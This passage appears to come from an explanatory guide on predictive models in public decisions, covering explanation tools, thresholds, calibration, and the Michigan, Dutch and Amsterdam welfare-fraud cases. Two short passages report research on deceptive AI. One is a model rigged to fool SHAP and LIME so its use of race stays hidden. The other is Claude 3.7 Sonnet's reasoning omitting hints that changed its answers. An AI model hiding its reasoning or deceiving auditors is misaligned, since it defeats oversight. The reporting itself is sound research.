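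A bigger problem is that, in changing fields, Lukas counts the model whose accuracy drops least as the winner, even if it was always less accurate. On intensive-care records, a neural network's AUC fell from 0.954 in the training period to 0.760 later, with a low of 0.740, while logistic regression stayed between 0.716 and 0.739. Lukas treats this as evidence for the simple model, but on these figures a hospital that wanted the better ranking of patients would still have chosen the network. The large drop does show that the network's training score was a poor guide to its later performance.

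Other comparisons cover only opaque models or only readable ones. *Machine learning for violence prediction* (Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 opaque models from 38 studies. Only three studies reported an external validation, and 31 had a high risk of bias. Half the models had fewer than ten violent cases per variable, although the guidelines recommend more than 20 for such methods. The review excluded readable models, so it can't show whether they would have done better. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods with one another on 216 data sets. For predicting quantities, GAMs built from many small trees and a method that searches for short formulas performed best. For yes-or-no questions, no method was reliably best. A team that finds one readable method inaccurate has therefore learned little about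 the others.

Inventors of new methods report small accuracy gaps between readable and opaque models. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026), three variants designed to be easier to inspect came within 0.12 percentage points of their opaque counterpart, averaged over 55 data sets. The variants predict by a weighted vote of past cases, but a neural network still computes how similar two cases are, so a person can follow only the last step. *XNNTab* (2025) presents another network designed to be interpretable, which beat standard readable models on nearly all the data sets tested. If that result holds elsewhere, the older readable models give up some accuracy. However, inventors tend to tune their own methods most carefully, and Rudin and Caruana also build the readable methods they recommend.

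The operator has to measure the gap on its own data. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with a simple formula or tree, moving on to a generalized additive model, and recording what each step adds. If two models flag equally many claims at the benefits agency, each extra percentage point of fraud caught means 500 more cases a year, and managers can judge whether that justifies a model whose mistakes they can't see.

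A test on fixed data may also undervalue a readable model. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods differed by at most 1% in performance. Her team and the power engineers found errors in the data by reading the simple models, and correcting those errors improved performance much more than the choice of method did.

Rudin proposes banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. Her weaker alternative would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. An agency buying a model can write the weaker rule into its contract without needing a law, and can require the vendor to try several readable methods with the same effort it put into its own.

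### When the choice of model decides who is flagged

When a problem has many good models, two of them can be equally accurate overall and still give the same person different outputs. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. When two yes-or-no models disagree about a case, exactly one of them is wrong, so the share of cases they disagree on can be as high as the sum of their error rates. For example, two credit models that are each right 72% of the time could disagree about as many as 56% of applicants.

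Equally accurate models can also rely on different variables. Rudin and colleagues scrambled one variable at a time in the FICO data and measured how much each model's error grew. Scrambling an outside credit score raised one opaque model's error by 18% and one readable model's by 1%. Scrambling the share of available credit in use raised the error of logistic regression by 23% and did not change the error of the same readable model. A rejected applicant could therefore hear a different reason, and perhaps get a different answer, depending on which model the bank chose. *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021) notes that this makes it difficult to automate decisions based on any one model.

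Suppose two models at the benefits agency both catch 90% of fraud and flag 2% of honest claims, which is 199,000 honest claims a year. If only half of these are the same claims, each model would lead to investigations of 99,500 honest families that the other would not flag, even though the vendor's test results would be identical for both models.

The agency can have the vendor train twenty models of about equal accuracy, using different methods and random seeds, and count how many flag each claim. If nineteen do, the flag depends little on the choice of model, but if only ten do, it is close to arbitrary, and a caseworker should look at the claim before anyone stops a payment. The vendor could also average the models, which Breiman found reduces the instability, though the average is harder to understand than any single model.

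Rudin and colleagues describe programs that list every good small decision tree for a data set; the list for the COMPAS data has 1,365 trees. An operator can pick a tree from such a list that treats groups more equally, or one whose predicted risk never falls as the number of past offences rises. The operator should use validation data to choose and should record the reasons. Models can agree and still be wrong, though, as the pneumonia models were about asthma.

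### How Shapley values divide a prediction

Shapley values are one of the most common ways to explain a single prediction from an opaque model. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members. When they are used to explain a model, the inputs are the members, and the amount to divide is the difference between the prediction for one person and the average prediction.

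1. Start from the average prediction for everyone.
2. Reveal the person's inputs one at a time, in some order, and record how much each one changes the prediction. For inputs not yet revealed, use other people's values and average the results.
3. Repeat this for every possible order.
4. Average the changes for each input. The average is its Shapley value.

Suppose a model predicts fraud from whether a claimant has moved house and whether she has a new bank account. The predicted chance is 2% for neither, 6% for a move alone, 4% for a new account alone and 16% for both. Half of all claimants have moved, half have a new account, and the two are unrelated, so the average prediction is 7%. For a claimant with both, an explanation has to account for the nine percentage points between her prediction and the average.

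Revealing the move first raises the prediction to 11%, halfway between 6% and 16%, and revealing the account then adds five points. In the other order, revealing the account raises the prediction to 10%, halfway between 4% and 16%, and revealing the move adds six points.

| Order | Points for the move | Points for the account |
|---|---|---|
| Move first | 4 | 5 |
| Account first | 6 | 3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 5 | 4 |

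The points add up to nine, as they must. They don't show that the combination is much riskier than either fact alone.

Predictions are harder to explain when inputs are correlated. Suppose 90% of people with a new account have also moved, and 90% of people with an old account have not. Take a model that ignores the age of the account and predicts 12% for people who have moved and 2% for everyone else. The average prediction is still 7%, so the tool has five percentage points to explain for our claimant. How it divides them between the account and the move depends on how it fills in the inputs it has not yet revealed.

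Some tools fill in the missing value by drawing it from all claimants. Revealing the account then changes nothing, and the tool attributes all five points to the move. This correctly describes the model's calculation, but with other data the method can create impossible combinations, such as a retired four-year-old.

Other tools draw the missing value only from people who share the facts already revealed. Of people with a new account, 90% have moved, so revealing the account first raises the prediction to 0.9 × 12% + 0.1 × 2%, or 11%. The account gets four points and the move gets one. If the move is revealed first, it gets five points and the account gets none. On average, the move gets three points and the account gets two, although the model does not use the account. A caseworker who read this chart might wrongly tell the claimant that her new account had raised her score.

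The same confusion arose in a dispute about COMPAS. Journalists at ProPublica approximated the score with a formula that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may depend only on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Her objection doesn't settle whether the effects of COMPAS are fair.

With hundreds of inputs there are far too many orders to calculate, so the tools also rely on sampling or shortcuts.

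### How explanation tools fail

For images, explanation tools often produce a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the picture that supposedly mattered. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several such tools by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers. This erased what the network had learned, so its maps should have changed completely. Some tools passed, but others produced much the same maps as before, which evidently traced the outlines in the picture and revealed little about the network. Rudin gives an example in which a photograph of a dog produces almost the same map for "Siberian husky" as for "transverse flute".

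Many explanation tools test a model on artificial cases, which a dishonest vendor can exploit. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed this in 2020 with SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's predictions on slightly altered versions of a case. They built a model that used only race to classify real people but switched to a harmless variable when it detected an altered case. The explanations often pointed to the harmless variable. An auditor can guard against this trick by testing the model on real records.

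Explanation tools can also contradict one another even when nobody has rigged them. In 2022, Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation tools on four data sets and found that the results often differed on which inputs mattered most, and even on whether an input raised or lowered the prediction. The data scientists they questioned mostly settled such conflicts by rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite tool.

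Better software won't remove every problem. In 2024, Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for sufficiently flexible models, a class of methods that includes Shapley values can do no better than guessing at some common questions, such as whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the prediction. Suppose two models that use only income both predict 12% for a claimant, and both average 7%, so income gets five points in each. An extra $100 a month might still raise her prediction in the first model and lower it in the second. The five points compare her with the average claimant and don't show how her prediction changes near her own income. Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva showed in the same year that, for some models, inputs that are irrelevant to a prediction can get larger Shapley values than those that determine it.

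Language models can explain their answers, but the explanations may omit factors that influenced them. Anthropic researchers tested this in 2025 by slipping hints into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer because of a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time.

Even a correct explanation helps only readers who understand it. Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists use explanation tools on data with planted faults, and surveyed another 197. Many trusted the charts too readily, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. One of the two tools displayed a GAM, so the problem also affects readable models, and an operator that buys one must still train people to read it. Experiments have also directly tested whether explanations improve the decisions of caseworkers and doctors.

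### What explanations can find, and what they cannot certify

Explanations are most useful to a builder who is looking for bugs. If "payment suspended" had leaked into the agency's training data, it would probably appear near the top of the chart for almost every flagged claim, and anyone who knew the office would ask why. In the X-ray study by Zech and colleagues, the network had picked up on the word "portable" printed on some images, which describes the machine and not the patient's lungs. An explanation only has to be accurate enough to suggest where to look, because the builder can then remove the suspicious variable, retrain the model and see what happens to the score.

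A sensible-looking explanation is much weaker evidence, since a bad model can produce one too. It can't show that a model ignores race, that an input causes the outcome, or that a claimant would not have been flagged if one fact had been different. The agency can test some of these questions more directly. To find out whether the model uses the bank account, it can change only that field in a thousand real claims and score them again. If no score changes, the model almost certainly makes little or no use of the field for claims like these. The same test on race would not detect a model that relies on zip code instead, so the agency also needs to compare how often the model flags honest claimants in each racial group.

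## Turning a score into a decision

Suppose the agency's fraud model passes every test and does in fact flag 90% of fraudulent claims and only 2% of honest ones. The agency still has to decide what to do about a flagged claim, and a flag from even an accurate model may justify very little action.

### Why most flags are wrong

Each year the model flags 45,000 of the 50,000 fraudulent claims and 199,000 of the 9,950,000 honest ones. Its precision is 45,000 out of 244,000, or 18%, so more than four in five flagged claims are honest.

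The cause is the low base rate, the share of all claims that are fraudulent. Before scoring, the odds that a claim is fraudulent are 1 to 199. A fraudulent claim is 45 times as likely as an honest one to be flagged (90% divided by 2%), so a flag raises the odds to 45 to 199, a probability of 18%. If 5% of claims were fraudulent, the odds would start at 1 to 19 and a flag would raise them to 45 to 19, or 70%. On a test set that is half fraud, precision would be 98%, so a vendor can truthfully report a much higher precision than the agency would get.

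### How high the probability must be

Let p be the probability that a claim is fraudulent, B the gain from acting on a fraudulent claim and C the harm from acting on an honest one. On average, acting gains pB and costs (1 − p)C. It is better than doing nothing when pB is larger than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

p > C/(B + C)

Suppose that stopping a fraud gains $2,000 whichever action the agency takes. The other amounts below are also invented.

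| Action | Harm if the claim is honest | Act above | Net result of doing it to all 244,000 flagged claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter with a question | $50 | 2.4% | gain of $80 million |
| Investigation | $400 | 16.7% | gain of $10 million |
| Suspended payment | $6,000 | 75% | loss of $1.1 billion |

The same flags justify a letter and, narrowly, an investigation, but suspending every flagged claim would be a disaster.

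However, the 18% is an average, and a flagged claim's probability of fraud may be much higher or lower. For example, the 20,000 highest-scoring claims might include 16,000 frauds. Then 80% of those claims would be fraudulent, but only 13% of the other 224,000 would be, which is too low to justify even an investigation. The agency should therefore apply the rule to each claim's probability.

The formula also compares each action only with doing nothing. If a letter alone would recover $1,200 of the $2,000, suspension gains $800 more than a letter on a fraudulent claim and does $5,950 more harm on an honest one. Suspension is then better than a letter only if the probability of fraud is above 88%.

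Nobody knows exactly how much harm missing a month's rent does to a family, and the agency may be tempted to set C too low because it keeps the savings while the family bears the harm. It can help to calculate how low C would have to be to justify suspension. At 18%, wrongly stopping a family's payment would have to do less than about $450 of harm. Few managers would defend that figure in public, so in this case they can decide without an exact value for C. The formula also can't override the law, which may require proof before a penalty whatever the savings.

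### Checking that a score is a probability

The threshold makes sense only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (Bellotti and Zhao, 2025) gives the example of a forecaster who puts the chance of rain between 70% and 80% on 50 days. If it rains on 38 of those days, the forecasts are about right. If it rains on only 20, they are badly calibrated, because luck would rarely move the total by more than about six days.

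The agency can run the same check by sorting claims into score bands and investigating a random 300 from each band. If 150 of the 300 claims with scores between 70% and 80% turn out to be fraudulent, the true rate in that band is probably between 44% and 56%, and a suspension based on a score of 75% would do more harm than good. The agency should repeat the check for different groups of claimants, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Calibration alone doesn't make a model useful, because a model that gave every claim a probability of 0.5% would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone choose between claims.

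Scores are often too high because the training data contains a larger share of positive cases than the population being scored. Builders of fraud models, for example, may train on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest claims so that the model has enough examples of fraud to learn from. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 in a population that is half fraud. At the agency, where the odds of fraud before scoring are 1 to 199, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 199, or a probability of about 4%. This correction works only if fraudulent and honest claims each look the same in the training set as they do at the agency.

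### Error bounds for a model nobody can read

Some models predict an amount, such as how much the agency has overpaid, and the user needs to know how far off the prediction could be. Conformal prediction adds a margin of error to any such model's predictions and requires no knowledge of how the model works.

1. Run the finished model on 1,000 held-out claims whose true overpayments are known.
2. Record the size of each error and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
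3. Take the 901st. Suppose it is $700.
4. Give every new prediction a margin of $700 either way, so that a prediction of $1,500 becomes a range from $800 to $2,200.

If the new claim resembles the old ones, its error is equally likely to hold any of the 1,001 places when all the errors are ranked from smallest to largest. The chance that it is no larger than the 901st is therefore at least 901/1,001, just over 90%. Using the 900th instead would give only 89.9%.

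The method assumes exchangeability, which means that the new claim and the held-out ones were equally likely to arrive in any order. A change in the law or in fraudsters' methods breaks this assumption. Bellotti and Zhao recommend testing the bounds on real outcomes anyway, partly because a coding error can also invalidate them. In one of their reported experiments, which estimated children's bone age from X-rays, the conformal ranges contained the true value at about the stated rate, while a rival method's rate was far off.

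The guarantee applies to the average over many cases. If 90% of claims come from cities and the ranges are right for 95% of those but only 45% of country claims, the overall figure is still 90%. For yes-or-no questions, the method gives a set of possible answers. Bellotti and Zhao describe a patient for whom the set at 95% confidence is disease B or disease D, and say that he has one of the two with 95% probability. But the 95% describes how often such sets include the right disease across all patients, and the chance for this patient may be higher or lower. The average can be almost worthless when an outcome is rare. Answering "honest" for every claim would be right 99.5% of the time at the agency and would miss every fraud. Computing the bounds separately for fraudulent and honest claims prevents this, if the agency has enough confirmed frauds.

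### Michigan treated a discrepancy as proof of fraud

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system, MiDAS, to decide whether people had obtained benefits by fraud. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports the best-known figure about MiDAS, that 93% of its findings were wrong. That figure came from a partial review. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the state had re-examined 22,427 of 53,633 cases and found no fraud in 20,965.

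The full review covered 62,784 cases in which people had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases*, 2017).

| Who made the finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer program, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

In total, the agency reversed about 44,000 findings, or 70%, and was refunding more than $20.8 million. It reversed a smaller share of the investigators' cases, but those cases may have been different to begin with, so the gap doesn't measure how much the investigators helped.

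In most of the reversed cases, people really had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. In other cases, employers had reported wages by the quarter, and the agency later discovered that people had not earned those wages in the weeks they claimed benefits. For example, someone who works in January and loses the job in February can legitimately have both wages and benefits on file for the same quarter.

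The review describes a program that decided cases using the information available, not a model that had learned to predict fraud. On this evidence, the harm came mainly from a rule that treated a mismatch in the records as proof of intent, and from the penalties that followed. A letter asking about the mismatch would have been reasonable.

People could appeal, but only 4,955 cases from the period ended in an appeal. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reported that the state's Auditor General found the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people. Judges reversed or modified 41% of all the agency's decisions that reached them in the year to September 2016.

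### In the Netherlands, the law multiplied small errors

The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal involved a trained model. *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021), a letter to parliament, explains how the tax authority's benefits office used it from April 2013 to November 2019. Each month the model scored every new or changed application for rent or childcare benefit from 0 to 1 for the risk of an error. The average score was 0.05. Staff checked the highest-scoring cases by hand before the office paid.

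For childcare benefit, the model selected the cases with the 100 highest scores, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). The staff could not see why the model had selected a case.

The model's scores determined who was checked and whose money arrived late. New applicants could wait a month, sometimes several, while existing recipients kept their old payment but waited for any increase. Until October 2018, not being a Dutch citizen raised a person's score for childcare benefit, which the data protection authority judged discriminatory. Single parents and families with incomes below €20,000 were overrepresented among the 1,000 highest childcare scores. The ministry attributes part of this to poorer families receiving the largest benefits, but it does not rule out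 bias. The authority later fined the finance minister €2.75 million for breaches of data-protection law (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021).

The largest debts had another cause. Parents had to estimate their income, received an advance and repaid any excess later. Michiel van Nispen (2024), who chaired a parliamentary inquiry, blamed the law, which had no hardship clause and contained an unclear article that contributed to an "all-or-nothing" approach, in which a small shortcoming could lead to a huge repayment. The chair of an earlier inquiry, Chris van Dam (2020), in *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag*, also criticised how officials applied the label "intent or gross negligence". He said that all three branches of the state had reason to examine their own conduct, including the courts, whose task is to protect individuals from laws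 applied too harshly.

Staff also wrongly cut the benefit when parents did not send documents or the office failed to record them properly. The tax authority handled suspected organised fraud separately, targeting childcare organisations and using parents' nationality in its own searches. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives the often-repeated total of nearly 35,000 wrongly accused parents. Because of these other causes, that total is not a count of the model's errors.

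A more accurate model would not have prevented the debts, because it would have found more genuine small mistakes, for which the law required large repayments. Choosing families at random would have removed the discrimination from the selection but left the repayments just as severe.

### Amsterdam tested its model and then dropped it

Amsterdam knew this history when it began to design Smart Check in 2019. The model flagged new welfare applications for investigation. It was a readable type of generalized additive model with 15 variables, and the city left out gender, nationality and age. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the system in the Algorithm Register, one employee would check each flag, a second would investigate and a third would decide.

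Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analysed the model with the city's help. The first version gave these results.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 35% | 53% |
| Flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 26% | 44% |
| Needed no investigation, out of those flagged | 40% | 33% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 14% | 18% |

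The second row suggests bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the third suggests bias against Dutch ones. Both can be true because an imperfect model generally can't equalise all of these measures when base rates differ. Here, the figures imply that investigators had labelled about 47% of the Dutch cases and 60% of the non-Dutch cases as needing investigation. Those labels may also have been biased, since they came from past investigations and depended on caseworkers' judgement.

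The city chose to equalise the last row, to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly. It reweighted the training cases by nationality, and the gap nearly disappeared in testing. In 2023 it ran the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Smart Check flagged more people than caseworkers had, was no better at finding the right ones, and wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often than others. The city stopped the pilot in November, having spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

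Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible, said he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm, but Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to improve it. Some of the technical evidence supports de Koning. More than half of the training cases were labelled "needs investigation", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of real applicants. If the scores were probabilities for the training cases, the city's threshold of 0.56 corresponds to at most about a 9% chance that a real applicant needed investigation. Lighthouse Reports also thinks the threshold was too low and would have been easy to raise, but it finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

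Chance may partly explain why women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. If the pilot included 800 women and 800 men and wrongly flagged a tenth of the men, the gap would be 18 people, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 15% of the time. With the actual numbers, the evidence may be stronger or weaker, but a pilot of this size could not reliably answer questions about small groups.

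Others thought the project was wrong from the start. A council of benefit recipients and advocates called it disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city, argued that correcting for nationality could still leave unfairness to groups such as migrant women. He also argued that a city should not judge people by predictions of this kind at all, an objection that better calibration would not address. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says that whether to use such algorithms is a difficult question, and suggests that preventing fraud might be a better aim.

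Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, objected that dropping the model meant going back to caseworkers, who the city's own analysis had found were biased against women and Dutch nationals. This is why a pilot needs a live comparison. Lighthouse Reports says that the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could not compare the model's errors with theirs during the pilot, but the Pulitzer Center account says that a person reviewed the same applications. The city was right not to expand a system that had failed its two main aims, but the pilot did not show that the old process was fairer.

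### From a flag to a penalty

The agency should write down which actions each level of evidence allows, and start with actions it can undo. A flag might justify a letter that asks about a specific fact while the payment continues. A reply gives the agency new evidence, but a missing reply is weaker evidence of fraud than it seems, because people move house, fall ill or fail to understand the letter, and offices lose replies. If 90% of honest claimants and 30% of fraudulent ones reply satisfactorily, those who don't would include 31,500 fraudulent claimants and 19,900 honest ones. The chance of fraud among them would be 61%, below the 75% needed to suspend a payment.

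A caseworker should find and examine independent evidence, such as an employer's weekly records, before anyone stops a payment, because reviewers who approve flags by default add little protection. A fraud penalty needs evidence of intent, which no overpayment score can provide. Where the law turns a small error into a ruinous debt, the agency should ask for the power to reduce the debt before buying a better way to find errors.

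The letter that announces a decision should give the disputed fact, the record it came from and the way to challenge it. A claimant can correct a statement like "Your employer reported wages for the week of 3 March", but not one like "Your score was 0.87". The appeal should go to someone who can change the decision, and the agency should not recover the money until the appeal ends. The agency should also count successful appeals, but a low count doesn't prove that its decisions are sound, because many wrongly accused people never appeal.

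Before the pilot starts, managers should also decide what result would end it. At the agency, the rule might be to stop suspensions if fewer than 75% of a random sample of 300 suspended claims prove fraudulent, or if honest claimants in any large group are suspended more than 1.25 times as often as the rest. The managers should choose the sample size in advance and run the old process on the same claims. In Amsterdam, de Koning and Groot Wassink saw the same results and disagreed about whether to continue. With a written limit, they would at least have had that argument before the model processed 1,600 people's applications.

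## Keeping the people who use the output attentive

The benefits agency requires a caseworker to find independent evidence before anyone stops a payment. This protects claimants only if she really looks for it, and automation bias makes that less likely. She makes an error of commission if she follows a wrong output despite evidence against it, for example by stopping a payment when the employer's weekly records clear the claimant. She makes an error of omission if she misses a fraud because the model did not flag the claim.

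In a 1999 flight simulation by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid missed events that it failed to flag. They also followed its wrong advice when it conflicted with instruments they knew to be accurate. People who had only the instruments did better at monitoring.

Caseworkers have little chance to learn from errors of omission. The agency's model leaves 9,756,000 claims a year unflagged, and about 5,000 of them, or one in 1,950, are fraudulent. A caseworker who spent ten minutes on each unflagged claim would need about two months of full-time work to find a fraudulent one. She would conclude that unflagged claims are safe, and she would be right about almost all of them.

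### Why people check less

Psychologists call it complacency when people check a system less than its error rate warrants. People can also miss things simply because they are rare, even when no model is involved. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search cluttered pictures for a target object. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

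A good record also discourages checking. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua explains this with a mathematical model in which a person either follows the machine or makes the effort to work out the answer herself. In a simplified version, suppose a caseworker thinks a check is worth the trouble only if the chance of an error is above 10%. If the model is wrong 15% of the time, she checks every case and catches every error. If the vendor reduces the error rate to 8%, she stops checking and all of those errors get through, so the better model produces worse decisions. This would happen even if her checks caught only half the weaker model's errors, because 7.5% of cases would then be wrong, compared with 8% with the better model.

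Time pressure has a similar effect. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that people may accept an output without checking it properly when a task demands more thought than they can give it. Spending ten minutes on each of the agency's 244,000 flagged claims would take about 40,700 hours a year. If the manager budgets for 20,000 hours, caseworkers will have to skip half the checks or rush all of them, whatever the manual requires.

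Shared responsibility can cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. Suppose one reviewer working alone catches 70% of errors. Two such reviewers, making unrelated mistakes, would together catch 91%. But if each relies on the other and catches only 45%, together they catch about 70%, and the agency pays two people to catch as many errors as one would alone. In a later flight simulation (2000), Skitka's team found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to make both kinds of error.

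### Showing people how the model works

A natural remedy is to show users how the model reached its answer. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and essentially the same predictions. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and some participants saw its formula while others saw only its output.

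People who saw the two-fact formula were best at anticipating its predictions. But they followed it no more closely than others did on ordinary apartments, where most people would have done better by accepting its figure. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who could not. The same thing happened in a second experiment with prices scaled down to ordinary American levels.

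Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a message pointing out the combination. These participants corrected the model more, and seeing the formula no longer put them at a significant disadvantage.

The participants were not professionals, and the test of large errors relied on only a few strange apartments. The experiments also don't show that readable models are useless, because the researchers had found the bathroom problem by reading the formula. An operator can have an expert study the formula at leisure, and can give caseworkers a simpler screen that warns them about unusual cases.

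Explanations have also failed to help clinicians when they most needed them. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. Without a model, they were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw predictions from a reasonably accurate model and from deliberately biased ones, and half of the clinicians also saw explanations.

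| Help the clinicians received | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 |
| Accurate model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The explanations were heatmaps laid over the X-rays, and they clearly showed the model using irrelevant features such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The heatmaps' apparent benefit with biased models could be due to chance. The confidence interval runs from a 2.7-point loss in accuracy to a 7.2-point gain, and even the largest gain in that range would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without a model.

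Explanations may add little even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions. It was 88.5% when they saw explanations as well, but this further increase was not statistically significant.

### Recruiters who overrode a better model

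Dell'Acqua tested his theory on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. He built the applications from an international test of adult skills, so he knew the right answers. He randomly gave each recruiter one of three models or none, and told those with a model how accurate it was. These are approximate results for the last 32 applications, after a practice period.

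| Model | Recruiters followed it | Recruiters were right | Time per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 20 seconds |
| Right about 75% of the time | 53% | 75.4% | 30 seconds |
| Right about 85% of the time | 74% | 74.4% | 19 seconds |
| Always right | 85% | 84.8% | 19 seconds |

The experiment provides good evidence that recruiters spent less time when they had a better model. Its evidence that a better model leads to worse decisions is much weaker, although people often cite it as proof. Chance would produce a gap as large as the one between 75.4% and 74.4% accuracy about half the time. The recruiters with the weaker model also did better on a second measure, which accounted for their confidence as well as their accuracy, but that difference was only borderline statistically significant.

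The economist Jason Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson. If the recruiters with the 85% model had accepted every recommendation, they would have been right 85% of the time, so their interventions lowered their accuracy by about 11 percentage points. He also notes that the instructions said the better model had performed "very well" and the other "well". This wording could explain some of the difference in effort.

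The recruiters with the perfect model sometimes rejected correct outputs, which is the opposite error to automation bias. They overrode the model in about 15% of cases, even though they knew it was correct more than 99% of the time. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) called this reluctance to rely on a model algorithm aversion. They found that people who had seen a model make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even after seeing the model do better. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites another experiment in which recruiters trusted recommendations from human experts more than those from AI.

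For a yes-or-no decision, simple arithmetic shows when a reviewer helps. Let a be the share of outputs that are right, c the share of wrong outputs that she corrects and s the share of right outputs that she spoils. She improves on the model only if

(1 − a)c > as

If a model is right 85% of the time and a reviewer corrects half its errors, she adds 7.5 percentage points to its accuracy, so she improves accuracy overall only if she changes fewer than 8.8% of its right outputs to wrong ones. If the model is right 99% of the time, the limit at the same correction rate is about 0.5%. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. A caseworker who blocks many justified suspensions to stop a few wrongful ones may reduce accuracy and still prevent more harm than she causes.

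### When people and models do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the model alone and the two together. The paper gives the differences in standard deviations so that tasks scored in different ways can be compared. On average, people with a model did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

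The results depended strongly on whether people or the model did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both, by 0.46, but when the model did better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54.

| Task | People alone | Model alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the model. Neither explanations nor showing the model's confidence made a significant difference on average. Combinations of people and models did better on creating something, such as a text or an image, than on choosing between fixed options, but the gain on creative tasks was not itself statistically significant.

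The results varied widely between experiments, and laboratory tasks may differ from real work. The comparison is also demanding, because an organisation often doesn't know in advance whether its staff or its model is better. The agency therefore has reason to test both on the same claims before choosing which should make the final decision.

Later trials fit this pattern. In 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult diagnostic cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors evidently made little use of a tool that could have helped them.

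In over 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the model's answer. They think it may work better to divide the task between the person and the model in advance, although only three of their experiments tried this and the gain could have been chance. Sweden's MASAI trial of breast screening tested the idea on a larger scale, with about 106,000 women. Software assigned each X-ray to one radiologist or two. According to results published in 2025, this method found 29% more cancers than the usual two readings and needed 44% fewer readings. The trial didn't test the software alone, so it can't show whether the combination did better than the software would have by itself.

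### Losing the skill to check

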